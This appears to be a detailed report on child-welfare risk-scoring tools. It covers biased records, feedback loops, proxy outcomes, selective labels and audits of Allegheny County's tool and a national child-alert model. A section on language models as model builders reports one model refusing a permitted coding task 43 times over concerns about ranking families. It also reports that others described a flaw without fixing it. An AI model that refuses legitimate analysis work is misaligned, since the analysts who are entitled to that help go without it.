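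Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) report in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* that the vast majority of children reported to Michigan's child-welfare hotline already had a history with child-welfare investigators or public benefit programs. Hotline staff look up a child's race in a database that earlier investigators filled in or, if it isn't there, in the family's applications for benefits such as health coverage, food assistance and child care.

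Families can also enter the records through hospitals. CBS News' *Moms of Black babies more likely to be flagged to police* describes how unverified allegations of drug use in pregnancy, often starting with unreliable hospital drug tests, reach law enforcement. A false positive can leave a family with a record before the baby goes home.

Investigations also create records. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) studied children whose cases fell just above the threshold at which a referral goes to investigation by default. These children had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the next two months, but the investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail, apparently because investigators discovered crimes in the home. If a county's model uses jail records, one investigation can raise the family's next score even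 when it finds no maltreatment.

### How many children have a record

A team led by Hyunil Kim used data from 2003 to 2014 to estimate that about 37 percent of American children go through a child protection investigation by age 18, according to WashU's *1 in 3 children investigated for abuse/neglect by 18*. *What kind of “poverty” predicts CPS contact* gives lifetime figures of 53 percent for Black children, 32 percent for Latino children and 28 percent for white children.

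These figures come from a synthetic life table, which works like an estimate of life expectancy. Researchers take the share of children at each age who have their first investigation in a given period, then imagine a child who grows up facing those rates. If the first-time rate is a constant h per year, the chance of at least one investigation by 18 is 1 − (1 − h)^18, so a rate of only 2.2 percent a year gives a chance of about 33 percent.

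Newer estimates are lower. Duke University's *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023* (2026) estimates the lifetime chance of an investigation at 32.2 percent, of confirmed maltreatment at 9.0 percent and of foster care at 3.6 percent. The earlier *Cumulative Prevalence of Confirmed Maltreatment and Foster Care Placement for US Children*, by Yi, Edwards and Wildeman, estimated the chance of confirmed maltreatment at about 11.7 percent. American Indian, Alaska Native and Black children still had the highest risks in 2023, according to Rutgers University-Newark's *Before the COVID-19 Pandemic, Children's Likelihood of Coming in Contact* (2026).

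The decline began before the pandemic but was steepest between 2019 and 2020. The researchers suggest that emergency rent support, a larger child tax credit and other aid may have reduced hardship. Schools also closed in 2020, so teachers had fewer chances to notice and report concerns. Less hardship or less reporting would produce the same fall in the records.

The method is sensitive to bad record-keeping. *Lifetime Prevalence of Child Maltreatment Reports, Substantiations, Intact Family Services* (Kim, Kim and Schneider, 2026) found that Illinois had given some children more than one identification number, so a second report on one child looked like a first report on another. The uncorrected data implied that nearly 50 percent of children would have a report by age 18. Matching Social Security numbers, which were available for about a third of the children, and adjusting the rest lowered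 the figure to 26.7 percent. The corrected figure was 52.8 percent for Black children and 22.3 percent for white children. If other states' files contain as many duplicates, the national figures are also too high.

National figures by race also have support from other methods. Mother Jones' *Child Protective Services Investigates Half of all Black Children in California* reports on a study that followed the half a million children born in the state in 1999. By age 18, half of the Black children and half of the Native American children had been through an investigation. In such a population, a model that counts earlier investigations is counting something that happens to half of Black children.

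### How a score can feed on its own records

Unequal recording can bias a model's predictions even when every record is true. In a hypothetical example, two areas, Hillside and Riverside, each have 10,000 children, and 5 percent of them, or 500, suffer harm in a year. Hillside's families mostly use private services, and officials record 20 percent of the harm there. Riverside has a county clinic, a benefit office and more police, and officials record 40 percent.

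The records therefore show 100 harmed children in Hillside, or 1 percent, and 200 in Riverside, or 2 percent. A model that fits these records perfectly will rate a Riverside child as twice as likely to suffer harm. Testing the model on another year's records will only confirm this result, because the same offices produced those records too.

Suppose the agency pays for 3,000 extra checks a year and sends them all to Riverside, the area with the higher score. Assume for simplicity that it picks children at random and that the checks always detect harm. The checks reach 150 harmed children, but officials would have recorded 60 of them anyway, so 90 are newly recorded.

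| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Children harmed | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Recorded before the model | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) |
| Extra checks | 0 | 3,000 |
| Harm that only the extra checks find | 0 | 90 |
| Recorded after the extra checks | 100 (1%) | 290 (2.9%) |

When the developers refit the model to the new records, it rates Riverside children at almost three times the risk of Hillside children, although the true rates of harm never differed. The 3,000 extra checks made in Riverside because of the model found 90 children who needed help. The same number of checks in Hillside would have found 120, because they would also have reached 150 harmed children, of whom only 30 were already on record.

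The feedback loop does not necessarily keep raising Riverside's recorded rate. With the same 3,000 checks each year, the rate stays at 2.9 percent, and it could never exceed 5 percent as long as every record is true. The result also depends heavily on how the agency uses the scores. If it splits the checks in proportion to them, with 1,000 for Hillside and 2,000 for Riverside, the recorded rates become 1.4 and 2.6 percent. The ratio between them then falls slightly, from 2 to about 1.9, still far from the true ratio of 1.

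Mistaken findings raise Riverside's recorded rate further. If investigators wrongly confirm maltreatment for 2 percent of the 2,850 unharmed children they check there, they add 57 false records, and the rate rises to about 3.5 percent. How often they make this mistake depends largely on whether they can tell neglect from poverty.

### Does the record show need or scrutiny?

Dorothy Roberts, a law professor, gave an early and influential account of the racial gap in *Shattered Bonds* (2001). She wrote that a day in any big city's dependency court would reveal "the unmistakable color of the child welfare system". She argues that agencies treat the effects of poverty and racism as the failings of individual parents and respond by taking children away. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, made a similar argument about Allegheny County's hotline tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018). The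 county's database covers people who use public services, so in her view the model treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

Some of this confusion of poverty with neglect is in the law. Overhage, Beyer and Iruka (2026) point to statutes that explicitly define neglect to include a parent's financial inability to provide. Under such a statute, an investigator who finds an empty refrigerator can correctly confirm neglect, and the record won't show that groceries would have solved the problem.

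Fong's fieldwork in Connecticut explains why so many families with no confirmed maltreatment are in the data. She observed investigations and interviewed mothers, investigators and the professionals who had reported the families. Teachers, doctors and others often made reports because they thought a family needed help and hoped that an agency with both services and legal power could provide it. Most of these investigations closed without a finding of maltreatment, but they left the mothers wary of schools, clinics and other places where staff might report them again. This fear could also distort the data in the opposite direction, because a clinic has no new records on a mother who stops going there.

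National statistics support the view that the higher rates mostly reflect higher need. Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, compared the ratio of Black to white children's reporting rates with the same ratio for measures that child protection agencies don't produce. These included social risks, such as child poverty and teenage births, and harms, such as infant mortality, very low birthweight and homicide. The ratio for reports was lower than the ratios for these outside measures. After a report, agencies in recent years were also less likely to substantiate the allegation or remove the child if the child was Black. Drake and colleagues conclude that the data give no evidence of over-reporting relative to these risks and harms. Drake attributes the higher rates to economic inequality, and says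 in WashU Brown School's *Data Show Disparities in Referrals to Child Protective Services* that Black children will have greater needs, including for protection, as long as that inequality persists.

The comparison with poverty supports this argument less than it seems to, because both sides would predict similar ratios for reports and poverty. Roberts and Eubanks also expect reports to follow poverty, since they think poverty attracts scrutiny. Infant deaths and homicides are better evidence because they don't depend on a caseworker's opinion of a mother, and they make it hard to believe that Black and white children face equal danger on average. But these deaths are rare and severe, while most findings concern neglect, so a community can have more of the worst harms and still be reported too often for things such as dirty kitchens.

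The lower substantiation rate for Black families is also ambiguous. It may mean that investigators treat these families fairly or even leniently. But the rate would also be lower if teachers and doctors reported Black families on weaker suspicion, because investigators would then substantiate a smaller share of the reports.

Researchers usually try to settle such questions by comparing families with similar incomes and circumstances. Drake and colleagues cite one study in which an 11 percent racial difference in substantiation shrank to 3 percent after modest adjustments. They also describe an older single-state study that found no difference after adjusting for income, but did find one when the researchers also adjusted for the caseworker's risk score. Results can therefore depend on which factors researchers adjust for. If families attract more scrutiny and more removals because they are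 poor, adjusting for poverty hides part of the unfairness that the researcher wanted to measure, but not adjusting for it can make real differences in danger look like bias.

### Comparing children who face the same risk

Baron and colleagues avoid this choice by comparing Black and white children who have the same potential for future maltreatment at home. They call the remaining gap in treatment an unwarranted disparity. This comparison is difficult because nobody can see what would have happened at home to a child who went into foster care.

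Michigan assigns cases almost by chance, which makes it possible to avoid this problem. The hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest. Local offices then give most screened-in cases to the next investigator in the rotation. Baron and colleagues left out the main exceptions, such as sexual abuse cases, which tend to go to experienced investigators. Workers on the same rotation therefore see similar families, but some workers place far fewer children in foster care than others.

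When a worker almost never places children in foster care, the later outcomes of the children left at home show the average risk for all the children in that worker's cases, including those whom a stricter worker would have removed. Many Michigan workers have placement rates close to zero. The researchers plotted each worker's placement rate against the later maltreatment rate of the children left at home, and extended the line to a placement rate of zero, separately for Black and white children.

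An invented example shows how this average makes up for the missing outcomes. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 children would suffer further maltreatment if all of them stayed at home, and that the agency observes 130 such cases among those who did stay. The other 10 must be among the children it removed, so it removed about 7 percent of the 140 high-risk children. Calculating this rate for each race and comparing the results gives the disparity among high-risk children, and a similar calculation gives the disparity among the rest. The overall figure averages the two disparities, weighted by how common each kind of case is.

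Baron and colleagues analyzed more than 200,000 calls and found that Black children were 1.1 percentage points more likely to end up in foster care than white children with the same risk. Michigan places only 2 percent of the children in these calls in foster care, so the relative difference is about 55 percent. The table breaks this difference down by stage.

| Decision | Average rate | Black–white gap at equal risk | Share of the final placement gap |
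|---|---|---|---|
| Screener sends the call to investigation | 60% | 5.0 points | 13 to 19% |
| Investigator places the child | 3.4% | 1.7 points | 81 to 87% |

The shares are ranges because a screener's decision affects placement only if an investigator later removes the child. Weighting the screeners' gap by the placement rate for white children puts their share of the placement gap at 13 percent, and using the higher rate for Black children puts it at 19 percent. A hotline tool that eliminated the racial gap in Michigan's screening would therefore leave at least four-fifths of the placement gap.

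Most of the disparity occurred among children who did face further maltreatment. The state placed 8.5 percent of the Black children in this group in foster care, compared with 4.5 percent of the white children. The gap was small among children who would have been safe at home. Baron and colleagues suggest that Michigan may err more by removing too few high-risk white children than by removing too many Black children. Related research in the state found that children at risk did better after placement, though studies elsewhere have reached different conclusions. Baron and colleagues roughly estimate that closing the placement gap by placing fewer Black children would widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10 percent.

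The result doesn't fully support either side's usual argument. Investigators treated equally endangered children differently by race, which contradicts the view that need explains the whole gap, but white children may have been the ones who fared worse. The pattern also depended on the investigator's race. In high-risk cases, white investigators placed Black children more often than white children, while Black investigators placed white children more often. Most of Michigan's investigators are white.

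The main weakness is the measure of risk, which is whether the family faced another investigation within six months. If neighbors and teachers are quicker to report Black families, Black children left at home will appear to be at higher risk than they are. Some of the disparity would then be mistaken for a difference in risk, and the true figure would be larger than 55 percent. Baron and colleagues study only what the agency does after a call, so they can't say whether the call was justified. In their data, white children were slightly more likely to face another investigation (an estimated 14.1 percent, against 12.9 percent for Black children). This is consistent with people reporting Black families on weaker grounds, but it doesn't prove that they do.

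A follow-up, *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), extended the method to most of the country and again found higher placement rates for Black children at equal risk. The disparity was 42 percent larger than conventional adjustments give. It shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer high-risk Black children. Drake and colleagues used the same federal data system but found no such disadvantage once children had been reported. Besides using different methods, they counted as Black only non-Hispanic children with no other recorded race, while the follow-up included Hispanic and multiracial Black children.

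Rittenhouse and colleagues applied Baron's approach to referrals in Allegheny County from before the hotline tool was introduced. Black children make up over half of the county's referrals, although only 13.5 percent of its population is Black. Screeners sent referrals involving Black children to investigation 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The gap was 6 points among referrals with the same risk score, which the researchers calculated afterwards, and 8.8 to 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. Because the score draws on families' histories with public agencies, an examiner who measures risk with it may well understate the disparity. This finding is more persuasive because two of the three researchers helped build the tool and had little interest in exaggerating the problem.

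### Checks an examiner can run

Before comparing groups, an examiner should test the fields that define them. Matching a sample of records on names, birth dates and Social Security numbers will show how many children are recorded under two identities, as in Illinois. The examiner should also check the race field against what families report about themselves. Baron, Doyle and colleagues found in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* that investigators misrecorded race for 8 to 9 percent of Black and white children, which hid about 24 percent of the disparity in placement.

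An agency that assigns cases in rotation can ask a statistician to repeat the Michigan analysis. One that doesn't can still calculate upper and lower limits on the risk that children would be investigated again if all were left at home. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 children and places 60, and 150 of the other 940 face another investigation within six months. If the placed children would have fared like those left at home, the group's risk is 150 / 940, or 16 percent. If all 60 would have been investigated again, it is 210 / 1,000, or 21 percent. The actual risk is between these limits, provided that the placed children were at least as endangered as the rest. The examiner can calculate the limits for each race and check whether a disparity remains at every combination of risks within them. If it disappears at some combinations, the examiner can't tell from the records alone whether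 the disparity is real.

Both methods rely on the agency's own records of later maltreatment, so the next step is to compare recorded rates with outside data, starting with hospital admissions for injuries. If Hillside and Riverside children break bones equally often but Riverside has twice as many maltreatment findings, closer observation of Riverside families is a likely reason. Injuries are safer to compare than doctors' codes for suspected abuse, because doctors may suspect some parents more readily than others. Baron and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that medical staff were more likely to report Black children with injuries of similar severity.

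In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) linked hospital and child welfare records in this way for a trial in Colorado. Where workers could not see the risk score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children by the hospital measure. The county also investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with the same underlying risk factors. A group can therefore have greater need and also face closer scrutiny, so an examiner who finds one should still check for the other.

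Hospital data miss most neglect because neglect seldom leads to a hospital stay. Researchers can use surveys to ask about hunger or lack of supervision, and to reach families that no agency knows. But people's memories of maltreatment change, and parents have good reason not to admit it to a stranger. Agreement between hospital data and surveys is stronger evidence than either source alone.

The last check is of the model's inputs. The examiner lists the agency that produced each one and marks those that exist only for people who use public services, such as treatment at a county clinic or receipt of food assistance. The developer then refits the model without the marked inputs. The examiner compares how well the two versions predict hospital injuries and removals, and looks at which families move above or below the cut-off. If the smaller model predicts injuries about as well, the dropped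 inputs were mostly identifying poor families. If it predicts injuries equally well but removals less well, the dropped inputs helped to predict what the agency does but added little to predicting what happens to the child.

Doing the comparison by income as well as by race can reveal changes that an audit of race alone would miss. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied tools for open investigations in 121 counties. The study found that after agencies adopted the tools, confirmed maltreatment fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among children in the high-risk group, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance.

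Dropping inputs can remove useful information. A record of treatment, for example, may show that a parent is getting help, and a model without it may score that parent too high. Dropping inputs also doesn't stop the feedback loop, because earlier referrals and investigations remain in the model, and a family known to many public offices is likely to have more of them. An examiner can measure how much they affect scores by refitting the model again without referrals that the agency screened out or investigated without a finding.

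## Checking what the score predicts

To interpret a score of 19, an examiner needs to know which event the model predicts. Allegheny County's public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". But the county's Department of Human Services explained in an April 2024 research summary that the model estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home in that time. These events differ because some children are harmed but never removed, and courts remove some who would have been safe at home.

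No agency has a full record of harm, so developers have to train their models on a proxy outcome. They have four main candidates.

| Outcome | Who creates the record | How common it is | What speaks for it | How the agency's conduct enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-referral | A caller and the hotline | About 25% of Allegheny calls, within six months | The hotline can observe it whether or not anyone investigated | An investigation may prevent the next call, or bring in more people who might make one |
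| Substantiation | An investigator | 7.2 per thousand American children a year | Someone has looked into the allegation | It depends on the investigator and on the state's definitions and standard of proof |
| Removal within two years | The agency and usually a judge | About 2% of the western county's screening-team referrals, and about 14% of investigated calls in one Allegheny dataset | It is serious, and a court usually reviews it | It rarely happens unless the agency investigates |
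| Severe injury or death | A hospital or medical examiner | Rare | It doesn't depend on a caseworker's opinion | Help or removal may prevent it |

The frequencies describe different groups of children, so they don't show which event is more common overall. The re-referral rate comes from Zhang and Coston's *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), and the 14 percent comes from the calls that Coston, Mishler and colleagues analyzed in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019).

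Severe injury is the outcome closest to what the public fears, but a single county has few cases to learn from, and counting injuries misses most neglect. Substantiation is far more common, but its frequency changes with the rules. Rule changes probably explain some of the fall in the number of American children with substantiated maltreatment, from about 656,000 in 2019, the figure given in *Implementation of SEEK in a Children’s Advocacy Center*, to 532,228 in 2024.

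A model trained on substantiation also treats every unsubstantiated report as a good outcome. Yet these reports strongly predict later substantiated investigations, fatal injuries and emergency visits, according to research cited in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*. A New Zealand study described by the American Academy of Pediatrics is evidence for using substantiation as the target. Among children who died from inflicted or unintentional injuries, half had scores at birth in the top 10 percent for risk of substantiated maltreatment, five times the share expected by chance.

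### Why Allegheny County dropped re-referral

The first version of Allegheny's tool ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and combined two models. One predicted removal within two years, and the other predicted re-referral after a screen-out. Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave any child on the call. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two children with removal scores of 12 and 7 and re-referral scores of 15 and 11. The screener saw a 15, with nothing to show that it predicted re-referral rather than removal.

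The developers abandoned the second model for several reasons. It could give high scores to children in custody disputes, where people call repeatedly about the same issue. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate step in the county's process, so a model of future referrals tended to overrepresent Black children. Screeners increasingly felt that calls with high re-referral scores were not the ones to investigate. Finally, when the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral score added nothing to the removal score.

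### The case for removal

A judge's review is one safeguard against careless removals. Another, in Allegheny County, is that investigators and later caseworkers never see the score, so a high score can't directly influence their decisions about removing a child. It can still contribute to a removal by making an investigation more likely.

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that a model trained on removals may predict how the system responds to a family instead of the child's underlying risk. To test this, they linked the county's referrals to records from the children's hospital that most local children use, and compared children whose referrals met the county's high-risk definition with the rest. The table gives the odds ratio for each type of hospital visit after the referral.

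| Hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. If 5 percent of the other children had an injury visit, a ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 8 percent of the high-risk group had one. This association is evidence that the removal score carries information about harm, and the injury data come from records that caseworkers did not write.

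Cancer was a placebo test, since maltreatment does not cause it. Across all children, the association between the score and cancer was weak enough to be chance. But for children who were not Black, the ratio was 1.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.16 to 2.43, and it was higher than their ratio for abusive injury. Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only", which these figures don't support. High-scoring families may have had more illness, or used that hospital more. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports a similar check in San Diego, where the scores had no relationship with medical visits unrelated to maltreatment.

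### What the records leave out

A second problem with removal, which hospital checks don't solve, is that the agency mostly observes it for families it chose to investigate. The developers of Allegheny's second version had 82,211 records, each pairing a child with a referral, but could use only the 45,801 that staff had screened in. The score therefore estimates the chance of removal *if the agency investigates*, as Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) states. But screeners receive it, as a number or a high-risk or low-risk label, before they decide whether to investigate.

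Suppose 100 families have identical records. In 40 cases the caller's account alarms the screeners, who investigate, and courts remove children from 8 of these families. A model trained on the 40 cases predicts a 20 percent chance of removal for all 100 families. If investigations of the other 60 would have led to only 3 removals, the true rate is 11 percent. We can't calculate this rate from the records because nobody investigated those 60. This is called the selective-labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes exist in the data. It is worst when the decisions depended on information the model doesn't have, in this case the caller's account.

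The decisions can also change the outcome. Suppose 4 of the 8 families avoided removal because the investigator arranged drug treatment. The data now show 4 removals among the 40 families, or 10 percent. The model ranks such families lower because the help worked, and an agency that follows the ranking may stop investigating the families it can help most. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for proxy outcomes, treats these intervention effects separately from selective labels. An examiner should too, because collecting the missing outcomes would not remove the effect of the help.

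Coston and colleagues used over 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline to measure how much intervention effects matter. They chose to predict re-referral within six months, the kind of outcome the county had dropped, because it can be observed after both screen-outs and investigations. They trained one model on all the calls and another on only the screened-out calls, so that the second would estimate the risk if nobody investigated.

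If the county had used the first model to choose about half the calls for investigation, its usual share, it would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which a child later went into foster care. With the second model, it would have investigated 73 percent of them. The first model still looked better in ordinary tests against recorded outcomes, because those outcomes reflect the same effects of past investigations.

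To compare the models fairly, Coston and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. They started with a predicted risk for every call, then corrected the predictions using the screened-out calls, giving more weight to those that closely resembled investigated ones. If calls of a certain kind had a 75 percent chance of investigation, each one that staff screened out counted as 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 calls.

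This works only if the data include everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the later outcome. Coston and colleagues admit that no one can test this assumption, but think it may be reasonable because their data included the allegations and the workers' ratings of risk and danger. The foster-care comparison needs a further assumption, that workers generally removed the children in the most danger.

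The research makes the county's choice look worse. Re-referral is a poor measure of harm, but an analyst can use it to estimate what happens without an investigation, which is what a screener has to judge. Removal is a more serious event, but it doesn't provide a basis for that estimate.

Researchers have tried other repairs. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a model of whether a child can safely go home from foster care, trained only on children who did go home. This restriction makes clear which decision the prediction depends on. However, workers presumably sent home the children they thought would do well, so the model may underestimate the risk to the rest. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) fills some of the gaps with the screeners' own decisions where screeners tended to agree. The method did best in all the simulations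 except those that represented its known weakness. Screeners who share a prejudice will also agree, so an agency would need some other evidence that their consensus is sound.

### A national model with an AUC of 0.94

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's child-alert system for the ministry responsible for it. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives the findings without naming the country.

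The model scored 3.9 million children with 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including education, criminal and child protection records. Each month, local childhood offices in pilot municipalities received lists of children to prioritize, with alerts for those at or above the 95th percentile. The score predicted entry into a protection program that separates a child from the family, but users understood it as a child's risk of vulnerability.

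The developers had tested five candidate outcomes and chose this one because the model could predict it best, although it was not the closest to a violation of children's rights. Many children suffer severe violations without entering such a program, because it has no room, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. The auditors concluded that the model estimated how close a child was to an administrative intervention. In practice, it directed workers to children who resembled past cases.

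The model's reported area under the ROC curve, or AUC, was 0.94. The ROC curve plots the share of true cases a model detects against the share of other children it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen child who experienced the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Suppose two removed children score 18 and 9, and three other children score 12, 5 and 3. The removed child has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

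An AUC depends on which children are being compared. Allegheny's second version had an AUC of 0.76 among investigated children, who had all been reported already. The national model's AUC was higher, but it also covered millions of children whom nobody had any reason to worry about. Including them makes ranking much easier, so the higher AUC doesn't make the national model better. Overlap between training and test data can also inflate an AUC. Allegheny's developers reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for the first version, but later found that this was too high because some siblings had been in both.

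The AUC also doesn't measure performance at the cut-off an agency uses. The national model predicted family separation, which happened to about 3 in every 1,000 children. At the alert threshold, it missed 27 percent of the children who were separated from their families. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that caseworkers should hear this figure first, because someone who thinks the model is "94 percent accurate" may ignore a child without an alert.

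They are right about the danger, but the detection rate should be read alongside the share of children flagged. Catching 73 percent of separations with alerts for 5 percent of children is about fifteen times better than chance. A model can also reach a high detection rate by flagging most children. The model in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* detected 98.5 percent of abuse and neglect cases, but it also flagged about nine in ten of the other children.

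The auditors found several patterns that fit their view of the model as a detector of poverty and past agency contact:

- Predicted risk rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell.
- Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction.
- Citizens received high-risk predictions at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, many of whom lacked the national identity number that would link their records.
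- Indigenous children received higher predicted risk than others, although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model.
- The model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Having information about the mother roughly doubled the chance of a high-risk prediction.

Some of these patterns might reflect real danger, but the published findings include no comparison with injuries or other independent measures of harm that could show whether they do. Before carrying out the audit, Eticas had also warned publicly that the model would detect poverty. Outsiders can't check the audit report because it hasn't been released.

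Other defects are harder to dismiss. The developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information from training and testing, but the system scored them every month. The model also gave large weights to a few very rare facts. For example, only 0.3 percent of the training records showed substance abuse by the mother, which the auditors considered too few for a reliable estimate. They recommended removing such facts from the model and handling them with explicit rules.

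### Language models as model builders

Analysts increasingly use language models to code predictive models, which can leave the choice of what to predict to the software. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favor.

In a November 2026 study, Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave each one a description of invented hotline records, with ten sample rows, and asked for code to predict re-referral and "inform future screening decisions". The description mentioned that families whose calls were screened in received services. The study tested whether the code would estimate the risk of re-referral if the agency screened the call out. The code could pass by training a predictor only on screened-out calls, for example, or by including the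 screening decision as an input and setting it to "screened out" for every prediction.

Each model received each of seven prompts 30 times. The prompts ranged from no hint to full instructions. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a human grader on 104 of 105 sampled answers from the newer models. The table shows how often the code estimated the right quantity.

| What the prompt added | Six models tested in August | Five newer models tested in September |
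|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 23% |
| A plain description of how screening can affect outcomes | 51% | 100% |
| The target, the assumption and the procedure | 99% | 100% |

Without a hint, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7, GPT-6 Sol in 3, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Of the 150 answers from these newer models, 86 described the problem without fixing it, and 63 of those stated that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation.

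GPT-5.6 Sol refused the task 43 times and GPT-5 once, citing concerns about ranking individual children and families. GPT-5.6 Sol offered code for overall statistics instead. It refused most often when the prompt gave no hint, in 21 of 60 attempts across two sets of invented records. None of the newer models refused.

As worded, the prompt without a hint was a request for a model of recorded re-referrals, so building one and explaining its limits was arguably a fair response. The study also didn't test whether a language model would flag the use of re-referral as a stand-in for harm, which was the problem in Allegheny. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to specify the target in the request, then check in the code which outcome and records it uses rather than rely on the explanation.

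### Predicting risk or the effect of help

Even a perfect estimate of a family's risk doesn't show whether an agency's help will work. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that developers should consider modeling the effect of an intervention instead. Suppose one family has a 40 percent risk of serious harm without a home-visiting program and 38 percent with it. Another has a 20 percent risk without the program and 8 percent with it. An agency using a risk model would give priority to families like the first, and every 100 places in the program would prevent 2 cases of harm. If it used a model of the program's effect, it would give priority to families like the second and prevent 12 cases with the same number of places.

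In the usual notation, Y(0) is the outcome without the program, Y(1) is the outcome with it, and X is what the agency knows about the family. A risk model ranks families by the expected value of Y(0) given X. If Y stands for harm, an effect model ranks them by the expected value of Y(0) − Y(1) given X. An ordinary model estimates neither, because it averages over whatever help past families got. Its predictions also go out of date when services change. If a county adds rent support that prevents removals, a model fitted to earlier years will overestimate the risk of removal.

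An effect model needs more data than a risk model. The agency must record which families received the program and track outcomes for similar families who did not. Both groups must include families of every kind the model will score. Unless the agency assigned places at random, the data must also include whatever led workers to choose one family over another. Giving one family a place must not affect another family's outcome, which is doubtful if the program has a waiting list.

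The choice of outcome matters even more here because investigations lead to removals. A model of an investigation's effect on removal would therefore make investigating look harmful almost everywhere. The agency would need a measure such as injuries treated in hospital, but these are rare. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 11,000 children in each group to reliably detect a fall in the injury rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, and far more to learn which families benefit most. By comparison, Allegheny's developers had data on 46,507 children from more than four years of referrals.

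There are also good reasons to rank by risk. Liu and colleagues note that helping the neediest first fits common ideas of fairness, even if the same resources would prevent more harm elsewhere. Child protection agencies also have a duty to respond when they suspect that a child is in danger, and can't pass over a child just because their services seldom help such families. A model that predicts the risk to a child if no one investigates is therefore better for hotline screening, while an effect model is better for allocating scarce voluntary services. Workers would still have to accept the effect model's advice, and in a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored the programs that an effect-based tool recommended for jobseekers.

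## Examining inputs, household scores and cut-offs in the Allegheny tool

After choosing an outcome to predict, developers must decide which records to use, how to combine the scores of children in a household, and which scores should trigger action. These decisions help determine which families an agency investigates, so they are partly policy decisions, even when developers treat them as technical. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, the county and outside auditors have published enough detail to examine each decision separately.

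The Allegheny Family Screening Tool affects only part of the hotline's work. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every referral that alleges abuse as the state defines it. County staff have discretion over the rest, which mostly allege neglect and made up 85 percent of the referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. For these, a screener runs the tool before recommending whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

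### What goes into the score

The first version was a logistic regression that used records of child welfare cases, county jail, juvenile probation, public benefits such as food stamps, and behavioral health (publicly funded treatment for mental illness or addiction). The second version, introduced in November 2018, used LASSO, which kept 126 of the 451 facts Vaithianathan and colleagues supplied about each child and referral. They added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the current allegation. They removed the benefit records and most of the behavioral health records because the source agencies had changed their data formats, not because of concerns about fairness.

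LASSO kept inputs such as earlier referrals, the months a parent spent in jail, the mother's education, whether Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) paid for the child's birth, and whether the hotline call came in the morning. It selects inputs that help predict removals, whether or not anyone can explain the connection.

Vaithianathan and colleagues compared several methods on the same data. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.64, LASSO had 0.760, and a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees, had 0.763. They chose LASSO partly because staff can check a list of weights more easily than hundreds of trees. The county provides the weights on request.

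It is harder to establish which version the county uses in 2026. The county's current web page describes the tool as in use but names no version. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in an article accepted in May 2026, call Version 3 the most recent and date it from July 2019. But the auditors discussed below call the model in use in July 2021 "V2.1", and use "V3" for a model in use by 2023 that again included behavioral health diagnoses. The current model is therefore probably a Version 3, but that label may cover more than one set of weights, so an examiner should ask for the weights and the date they went live.

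### Inputs a family can never shed

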